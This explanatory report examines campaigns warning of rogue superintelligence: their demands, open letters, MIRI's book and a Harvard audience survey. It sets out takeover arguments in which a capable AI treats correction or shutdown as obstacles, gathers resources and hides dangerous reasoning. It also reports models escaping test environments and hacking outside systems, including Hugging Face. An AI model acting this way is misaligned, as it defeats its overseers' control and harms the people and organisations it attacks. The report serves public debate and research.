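# Public Campaigns About the Risk of Rogue Superintelligence: Their Aims and How to Judge Their Effect

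## What the campaigns warn of, what they ask for, and what counts as an effect

Since 2023, a handful of advocacy groups have tried to convince the public and lawmakers that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. They fear a rogue artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, pursues goals its makers did not intend, and can no longer be stopped. No superintelligent system exists yet. The groups have circulated open letters, published a bestselling book, bought adverts, paid video makers, held protests and briefed members of several parliaments. Judging whether any of this worked requires knowing what the campaigners claim, which remedy each wants, and what would count as an effect.

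### The warning

The campaigners begin with the AI companies' own plans. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has called his firm above all "a superintelligence research company" and has also called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, gives a much longer version of the argument. It explains that engineers write a learning procedure and run it on enormous amounts of data, which produces a neural network whose inner workings they cannot read. MIRI calls modern AI systems "grown" because engineers do not write them line by line. Training shapes how a system behaves, but the system can behave as its makers wish without having acquired the goal they intended.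 MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nourishment until people invented junk food.

The next step in the argument is that a system able to finish long, difficult tasks must be persistent, in the sense that it works around obstacles. This is all MIRI means by "goal-oriented behavior". The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it responds to every attempt to block its plan with a new plan. If a system far more capable than its makers were as persistent and had a slightly wrong goal, people who tried to correct it or switch it off would be obstacles too. Money, computers and energy would be useful to it, as they are for almost any goal. On this account, humanity dies because it is in the way, without any malice from the system. Developers would also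 have to succeed with the first system powerful enough to matter, since a failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner whom MIRI quotes in support, has given lower figures of 10 per cent within 20 years in one statement and more than 50 per cent in another. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI says it would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

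### The groups and their demands

Five groups do most of the campaigning:

- MIRI worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and then turned to raising the alarm, as MIRI (2025) recounts in an appeal to donors.
- ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, is a non-profit with British and American arms. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, its staff draft bills, brief policymakers and produce videos.
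- The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit best known for its open letters.
- The Center for AI Safety does technical research and trains researchers as well as advocating, as Center for AI Safety's *About us* sets out.
- PauseAI is a volunteer movement of local groups that protest and lobby.

The campaigns mostly agree on the warning but disagree on the remedy. The mildest text is the single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), whose signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It proposes no policy, which presumably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign.

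Regulation goes a step further. Companies can keep developing AI, but only under binding rules, such as tests that a model must pass before release. ControlAI's own goal is stricter, but its strategist Gabriel Alfour writes in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that the campaign for which it collects British lawmakers' names covers binding regulation as well as extinction and superintelligence.

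Others want AI development to slow down, or at least want the means to slow it. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so the signatories leave open whether it will. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research and forcing the companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

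A conditional halt stops development until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that would also cover less capable systems. It would bar the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, unless developers could guarantee their safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took over 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or was likely to outperform GPT-4.

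ControlAI and MIRI want an outright international prohibition. MIRI would first have governments build what it calls an "off-switch" by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could stop the work once the political will existed. An outright prohibition is hard to separate clearly from a conditional halt. MIRI speaks of delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary, which implies that the ban would eventually end, and the Future of Life Institute's conditions for lifting a halt might never be met. The main difference is whether campaigners state those conditions in advance.

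These distinctions determine what counts as success. If Congress funded tools to pace AI, the signatories of July 2026 would have what they asked for. But Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and assures readers that a ban would leave other AI development free to continue. ControlAI is more direct about the drawbacks of a ban when it writes for donors. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, concedes that a ban would at a minimum slow general-purpose AI significantly, and that countries would forgo economic and military advantages.

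### From exposure to enforcement

Apart from the general call to make the risk a priority, these demands require laws or treaties, which none of the groups can pass themselves. For a campaign to succeed through the public, people must come across its message, understand it, grow concerned, and give the issue weight against everything else they care about. Some of them must then write to a representative or change their vote. Lawmakers must then pass a law, and officials must enforce it. Campaigns can also skip the early steps by going to lawmakers directly. ControlAI does both, advertising to the public and briefing lawmakers.

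A small example makes the terms easier to follow. Parents want a lower speed limit on the road outside a school, so they hang posters along it. Reach is how many people saw a poster, and for how long. Advertisers often count impressions instead, which are single showings, so a commuter who drives past ten times adds ten. Concern is how worried residents say they are when asked about the road. Salience is how much the road matters to them compared with other issues. Answers about concern can be a misleading guide to salience, because a resident may be very worried about the traffic and still choose a councillor for her views on parking charges.

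Suppose the council lowers the limit a month after a lorry hit a cyclist on that road. The counterfactual is what the council would have done if the parents had hung no posters. Nobody can observe this, so it has to be estimated, for instance from a similar road that had a crash but no posters. Attribution means dividing the change between the posters, the crash and any other causes. Even after the new limit takes effect, drivers may ignore it until the police enforce it with a camera.

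Outside events can make an AI campaign's effect hard to isolate. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, by Miotti's count, more than 70 British parliamentarians called on the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers since November 2024, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. Quite possibly neither the resignation nor the briefings would have prompted the call alone, in which case there is no sensible way to divide the credit into percentages.

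Campaigners themselves report that success at one step does not ensure success at the next. PauseAI writes in its *Theory of Change* that there are enough concerned experts and enough public support, since most people already want AI to slow down, but there is still no pause. The group blames the race between companies and between countries, a lack of urgency, and the difficulty of making policy for a danger nobody has experienced. MIRI reports better conversations with members of Congress since its book came out, but adds that it "remains to be seen" how far these lead to action.

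Commenters on Alfour's post argued about whether a lawmaker's signature reflects the lawmaker's priorities. One searched the web for five of the members of parliament who had signed ControlAI's statement and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Five is a tiny sample and a web search misses a good deal, but whether signatories have spoken publicly is the right thing to check. Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they would have to accept the worldview behind it to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

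The last step in the chain is an enforced international treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) offers a draft that it describes as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but it says the political will does not exist. Signing a treaty would not be enough either, since some nations might go ahead regardless. MIRI's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges this and calls for monitoring and strict enforcement.

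Failure at an early link proves less than one might think, too. A minister can act on a briefing while the polls stay flat.

### Whether an effect is a good one

The parents may get their speed limit and find that drivers now cut through a street with a nursery on it. The posters would have worked, but the town might not be safer. It is even harder to judge whether a successful campaign about AI has done good, because people disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Surveys and experiments can help show whether a campaign changed minds, but whether it should have depends on the truth of the warning and the downsides of the remedy.

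Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, thinks the warning misdescribes the technology. His Persuasion essay, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, replies to Miotti's article in the same magazine and disputes three assumptions. He argues that intelligence is a judgement, more like beauty than a quantity, so it makes little sense to talk of machines overtaking people on a single scale. A program that passes the bar exam, for example, is still not a lawyer. He also argues that self-improvement is not new, since programs have translated and improved other programs since the early days of computing, and that it has limits. A programmer can cut a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but can't make a page arrive before the user asks for it. His third argument is that computers have no intentions of their own,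 so even a superintelligent one would do nothing until it received input.

Kaplan thinks AI can do harm, and he wants government standards and independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. But he argues that frightening people with talk of extinction could drown out that more sober discussion, and that a ban could deprive the world of vaccines and self-driving cars. He also calls the ban unworkable, because no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from its predecessors and nobody can tell from satellite images whether a data centre runs AI or streams films. A reader who accepts all this will see every newly worried voter as a harm done by the campaigns, whereas Miotti would see a gain.

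The campaigners had answers to much of this before Kaplan wrote. MIRI's argument does not need a single scale of intelligence, because MIRI defines superintelligence by results, as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in economic, scientific and military activities. The argument also requires only that any ceiling on improvement lie well above human ability. The browser example shows that a ceiling exists, but not where it is. MIRI expects a high one, partly because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. That speed difference is a reason to doubt that progress will stall at the human level, but it does not show where progress will stop.

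The two sides disagree less about goals than they seem to. Kaplan writes that a system that departs from its instructions has a "bug". MIRI could accept the word, since it argues that nobody knows how to find and remove that bug before the system is too powerful to correct. Kaplan trusts inspection more than MIRI does, because a user can open a chatbot's written reasoning and follow it. MIRI fears that training systems not to show dangerous thoughts will teach them to hide those thoughts.

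Both sides also cite the same incident as support. In July 2026 news broke that an OpenAI model under test had escaped its closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software library. Miotti writes of rogue agents. Kaplan, writing a day later, points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced attacks, and that the model then finished its task and reported back. In his account, the model had no aims of its own. But it did treat its confinement as an obstacle to the task, which is the behaviour MIRI's argument depends on.

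For enforcement, Miotti relies on a narrow supply chain, in which one Taiwanese firm makes almost all the most advanced AI chips using machines from a single Dutch company. Scher and colleagues would track the chips and verify what their owners use them for. This partly answers the point about data centres but does not provide the missing test for superintelligence. They would limit the amount of computing used in training, which would also restrict systems that are nowhere near dangerous, and they admit that better methods could make the limit less effective.

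The remaining charge, crowding out, is older than Kaplan's essay. O'Shaughnessy (2023) raised it in September 2023 in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, and the scholarly paper *AI and the falling sky* argues that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms already under way. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* with 10,800 people, a figure Hoes gives in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Participants who had read apocalyptic warnings stayed alert to present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and still ranked these first. The charge therefore looks weak for the public. But the experiment does not cover legislators, who have limited time for any bill, and ControlAI deliberately keeps other AI risks out of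 its messages because it expects vaguer worries to produce half-measures. A lawmaker who agreed might well spend less time on the testing and standards that Kaplan wants.

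## Open letters and one-sentence statements, 2023 to 2026

The campaigns began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose demand the AI industry ignored. Over the next three years, campaigners and company staff published three more texts, each with a different request and different signatories.

### Two texts in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key company, and governments were to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments*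 (2023) that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the founder of a Quebec research institute, signed the letter, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Elon Musk also signed. By early August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. Its organisers wanted a six-month pause, but none took place. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) later put it. On the day that ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* covered the letter, the British government published a white paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". Ministers must have drafted the paper well before, so it was hardly a reply to the letter.

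On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) that hundreds of business leaders and academics had signed. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, a former president of Estonia, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook.

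The earlier letter may have made this one easier to sign. But GPT-4 also came out in March, so anyone it alarmed had two months to think before signing. The order of events fits both explanations.

The center's *Statement on AI Risk* begins by acknowledging that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The center wanted to open up discussion and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post published the same day, it hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming like cranks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*). The statement didn't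 ask anyone to do anything specific, so no later event can count as compliance or refusal.

### From a ban to "pacing"

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued another statement, which made the strongest demand of the four: a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence. But Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

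*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is the launch announcement, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. It lists Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. It also lists a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The announcement names no head of a leading AI company.

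As in 2023, the organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge, this time of the experts and public figures "who oppose a rush to superintelligence". They also wanted to show that the companies were proceeding without consent, and they released a national poll with the statement. News organisations around the world covered the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. No prohibition followed. The institute's next big coalition text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, covered a wider set of principles.

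The fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), is a request from AI company employees to the US government for tools to pace AI development. The signatories explain that their companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei and Google's head of AI safety. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another lab, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

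The list had 1,134 names at launch. That evening akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy that listed 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Much happened in the weeks after the letter, but it is hard to know what the letter caused because OpenAI had disclosed the breach at Hugging Face only a week before it. On the day of publication, Altman said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects this remark, which sounds like an answer to the letter, with the breach, the first that Altman said he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic endorsed the letter at once, but in June it had already published research pointing to the need for such tools, so its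 endorsement can't count as a change of mind.

Lawmakers cited the letter too. The Next Web reported that Congressman Ted Lieu linked it to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed the letter a week after publication, though he first described OpenAI and Anthropic models escaping their test environments and hacking real organisations. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to join "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier", in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They too began with alarming behaviour by AI models. The wording is better evidence of influence than the timing, because people would be unlikely to come up with "pace the frontier" on their own. The employees probably gave these lawmakers words for a worry that the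 incidents had already made urgent.

### What a list of names does

An engineer at an AI company may fear that her work will end in catastrophe but assume that her colleagues don't share the fear. If half of them do share it but make the same assumption, they all stay quiet. A public list makes their fear common knowledge, because each signatory can see the other names and knows that the others can see hers. Miotti and his ControlAI colleagues describe this kind of silence among AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. They report that many of these researchers arrange their lives around the risk of extinction but do not talk about it publicly. Some hesitation evidently remains, since 267 of the 1,134 employees on the launch-day list signed anonymously.

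A member of parliament who cannot assess an argument about neural networks can still see from the list of signatories that the people who build them are worried. For this purpose, a few well-known names that reach the right office may matter more than a large readership.

Organisers have to write something that the people they want will sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the employees' letter is about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatories. The letter avoids the words "pause" and "slowdown", does not mention extinction, and asks only for preparations. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted at length in the same post, calls this "softpedaling". He says that if engineers were arguing over whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 per cent chance of disaster or a 90 per cent chance, the authorities would close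 it, and a statement from its builders about better commutes would not reassure anyone. He also objects that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while a signatory could mean the end of humanity.

Soares is right that vague wording weakens the evidence a letter provides. One OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping, while another wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban in the near future. An outsider can infer that both want the means to slow down, but not that they agree on when to use them. The qualifications may not reach the public either. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's audience that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI, but the letter does not ask for that.

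There is some evidence that the letter changed the minds of people who already cared. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, also quoted by thezvi, raised his estimate of the chance that the world would handle AI cautiously, largely because of the letter. But this is one man's guess, and he was not among the people who most needed persuading.

### Better measures than signatures

The number of signatures, which campaigners like to report, is a poor measure of this mechanism. The Center for AI Safety's statement had a few hundred signatories, but three of them were company heads, and the Future of Life Institute's tens of thousands of signatures could not make up for their absence. Totals also depend on how organisers collect signatures. Some people named as signatories of the pause letter denied signing it, according to ITPro, whereas the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email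 or personal contact.

The signature counts published for the Statement on Superintelligence are hard to reconcile. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 public figures at launch, while the institute claimed over 15,000 signatures that evening. On 26 July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Eight days later the institute's main website showed 134,015. Either the total nearly doubled in those eight days or the two websites count different things. The institute does not explain the difference on either site.

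A signature total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided the employees' signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. Describing the signatories as "4 per cent of staff" gives a rather different impression from describing them as "more than a thousand insiders". However, the staff numbers are rough, and employees who did not sign may not have seen the letter or may have feared for their jobs.

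A better approach would be to ask whether a letter's intended audience has heard of it. ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and Miotti and colleagues report that most had never heard of the 2023 statement before the meeting. This is the staff's general impression, not a survey, and ControlAI raises money by arguing that lawmakers lack awareness. The lawmakers who agreed to meet were not a random sample either, but if anything, people willing to discuss extinction from AI would probably know the statement better than their colleagues do. Altman and Hinton had signed it and it had made headlines around the world, yet most of these lawmakers had apparently missed or forgotten it.

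Still, ControlAI says the statement has "greatly helped" its work, presumably because a briefer can show a sceptical politician who signed it. A letter can therefore have most of its effect years later, when someone else uses it in a meeting. Researchers could look for this by searching parliamentary records and hearing transcripts for mentions of each letter, and checking whether the speaker used it to support a specific measure. Gottheimer's statement would count as a mention, but he uses the letter to support "clear, mandatory rules", which the employees did not ask for.

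Signers' later conduct also helps show how serious they were. Lawmakers told about a single signature from years ago find it "weak and almost fake", according to Miotti and colleagues, because they would expect people who fear the end of humanity to keep saying so. Bengio has signed three of the four texts. Musk's record is less consistent. He signed the call for a pause in 2023, but thezvi notes that his company SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, is conspicuously missing from the employees' letter of 2026. Jacob Coxon was already on that letter's launch-day list when his resignation from Anthropic made news in September 2026. His signature did not cause his resignation, but the two together suggest that at least one person on the list was serious.

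### The charge that warnings are advertising

On the day of the 2023 statement, a *Los Angeles Times* headline asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Skeptics suspect that a company head who warns that his product could end the world is also boasting about its power, which may appeal to investors and customers. Some also charge that large companies invite regulation because smaller rivals will struggle to comply with it. The Next Web reported a blunter objection to the employees' letter from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote, "They could just stop." The signatories answer that a company that stopped alone would fall behind, which may be true but is also convenient for the company to believe.

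In July 2026, less than three weeks before the employees' letter, Anthropic launched a campaign about people's hopes and fears for AI, which it announced in *Inviting hard questions* (2026). The campaign's television advert, shown during a World Cup quarter-final, opens with a burning house. A voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and the film cuts to rows of gravestones. It ends with the line "There's hope in hard questions". Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, thought the company was acting concerned to convince people that it was the industry's good guy.

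At least one company, Anthropic, has paid to put the fear of AI in an advert. But the advert promotes Anthropic's trustworthiness rather than the power of its product, so it doesn't quite fit the charge. According to NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire*, Altman wrote that he had taken the advert for satire, and marketing professionals complained that viewers would remember the apocalyptic images and forget the message. Others found the film honest, even beautiful. These reactions don't show how the advert affected Anthropic's sales or reputation, since people who post about adverts are not a representative sample of customers.

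Companies often behave as though talk of extinction were bad for business. Miotti and colleagues cite Anthropic's head of growth, who said the company keeps adjusting its communications to sound "softer" and "less over the top". They also describe a US senator asking Altman whether he meant jobs when he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. Altman did not correct him and talked about employment. ControlAI has its own reasons to accuse the companies of hiding the danger, but a chief executive who wanted to use extinction as advertising would hardly have passed up that opportunity. Companies also disagree about how to discuss the risk. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

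The charge also does not explain why many people with no AI product to sell signed. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk, and he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that month. Even a commercial motive would not make the warning false.

A signer's motive does affect how much an endorsement should count as evidence. Amodei knows what his company's models can do but has a stake in how the public sees them. Prince Harry has no such stake but knows little about the models. Hinton had the knowledge and gave up his job before he signed, so his endorsement is harder to dismiss than theirs.

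## MIRI's book and its "Do Not Accept" adverts

An open letter can show that experts are worried, but it has little room to explain why. In September 2025 MIRI published its full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 256-page book for general readers. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, "Do Not Accept", with a film that omits nearly all of that argument.

### Why a research institute turned to publicity

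MIRI's technical research dealt with alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. In April 2024, MIRI (2024) told newsletter readers that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about anyone solving this problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt work on the most advanced systems for a very long time. It therefore made public communication and policy change its top priority, though it continued some technical research.

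The outreach began in early 2023, when MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME and gave a TED talk. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI then tried podcasts, opinion pieces and interviews. MIRI wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that it is "hard to measure the effectiveness of these various channels", so it decided to use many of them at once and hoped to add books and videos.

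MIRI defended this approach to donors in late 2025, saying it wanted to try many odd things that each had a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one. That is reasonable when nobody knows what works, but it makes results hard to judge, because a donor who doesn't know what a project was supposed to achieve can't tell whether it failed.

The book was the largest of these efforts. A MIRI newsletter item published before the launch, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls the book the institute's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". Yudkowsky wrote it with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They set out the case that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers, and end by calling for a treaty. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website,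 repeats that demand and invites readers to a march in Washington. MIRI asks people to contact their representatives and to pledge to attend the march, which will happen only if 100,000 others pledge too.

### How far the book travelled

The book reached eighth and then seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's newsletters and fundraising appeal give these placings but not the number of copies sold. A placing shows only how a book did against others in the same week, and organised buying can improve it. MIRI had urged its supporters to order early and offered two online events with the authors to those who did. In March, MIRI (2026) wrote that without these supporters' help "we might never have gotten on" the list. The placing therefore partly measures how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed with it. It may still have brought the book to other people's attention,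 since shops and journalists follow bestsellers.

By June 2026 the book was out in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), with German and Mandarin editions expected later that year. The Mandarin edition may matter most, because a treaty without China would achieve little.

MIRI (2025) lists interviews the authors gave to CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS and many podcasts. It reports millions of views for these appearances, but not how many people watched or for how long. Critics disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, while the *Guardian*'s David Shariatmadari found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future should read it. An unusually mixed group endorsed the book, including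 the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon, the economist Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general.

Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026. He mentioned it again a month later when he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. This is better evidence than most of what MIRI reports, because Sherman named the book himself in public. It shows that the book reached him, though he might have taken up the issue anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares also joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. In April Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat from AI, where he said that there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

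In its December 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI said it was "early to confidently assess the book's impact" but saw promising signs. It said that reporters on the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that the staff's friends and the strangers they met seemed more aware of the danger, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. But the people MIRI's staff meet are not a representative sample of the public, and politicians have reason to be polite about a book when they meet its author. MIRI also said that it needed to hire someone to measure which messages work.

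By early November 2026, MIRI was writing that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It said this followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls from company heads and staff for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. The book may have prepared some people to take those events seriously, but the events would have made news without it, and nobody has estimated how much the book added to the conversation.

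MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, but doesn't give a figure. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in total in 2025, including research and administration, which sets an upper limit on that year's spending on the book. Without a sales count or a separate cost for the book, even the cost per reader can't be calculated.

### A survey before and after a talk

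The only published measurement of how the book's argument affects an audience comes from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares themselves wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

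Attendees answered the same questions anonymously on their phones at the start and at the end. They estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven bands, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, and said how confident they were in their answer. They also said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended. The first survey was filled in by 129 of them and the second by 113, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people who had done both.

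| Answers of the 89 matched participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% band (midpoint 50%) | 60–80% band (midpoint 70%) |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Mean confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| "Very" or "completely" confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
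| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose by only about 6 points. The median exaggerates the change because it is the middle answer, and with bands this wide it can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same estimate both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. MIRI told its supporters that the talk "made waves", which is generous given that three-fifths of the participants did not change their estimates.

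Chance alone is a poor explanation for the movement. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split of 29 to 6 would be very improbable. Kestin and Soares calculate that the split is 3,734 times more likely if the true chance of moving up was the observed 29 in 35 than if up and down were equally likely. But this calculation doesn't show whether the speaker's arguments or something else moved people.

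Agreement on the question of priority was already at 93 per cent, so it had almost no room to rise. It reached 96 per cent because two more people agreed, while the number who agreed strongly rose by eleven. For comparison, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

Participants who said they had known less about the subject tended to raise their estimates more. Among the 15 who had known a little, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This pattern fits MIRI's hope that the argument persuades people when they first hear it, but it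 also fits the possibility that the argument is most persuasive to people who don't yet know the replies. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show which explanation is right. Participants also rated their prior knowledge only at the end, when an hour of unfamiliar material might have made them rate it lower.

#### What the survey cannot show

The audience chose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly half of the matched participants already knew a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts. Their median estimate on arrival was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that did not ask them to assume companies would go unimpeded. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the talk would affect people who would never have come. Half of the attendees are also missing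 from the matched results, including 40 who answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them had left unimpressed, the measured average shift would be too large.

The study had no comparison group either. Spending an hour thinking about AI might raise people's estimates whatever the speaker said, and so might answering the same question twice. If Harvard had assigned seats by lottery and surveyed the people who missed out, or had sent some of the audience to a different talk on AI, the difference between the groups would have been much better evidence of the effect of Soares's talk.

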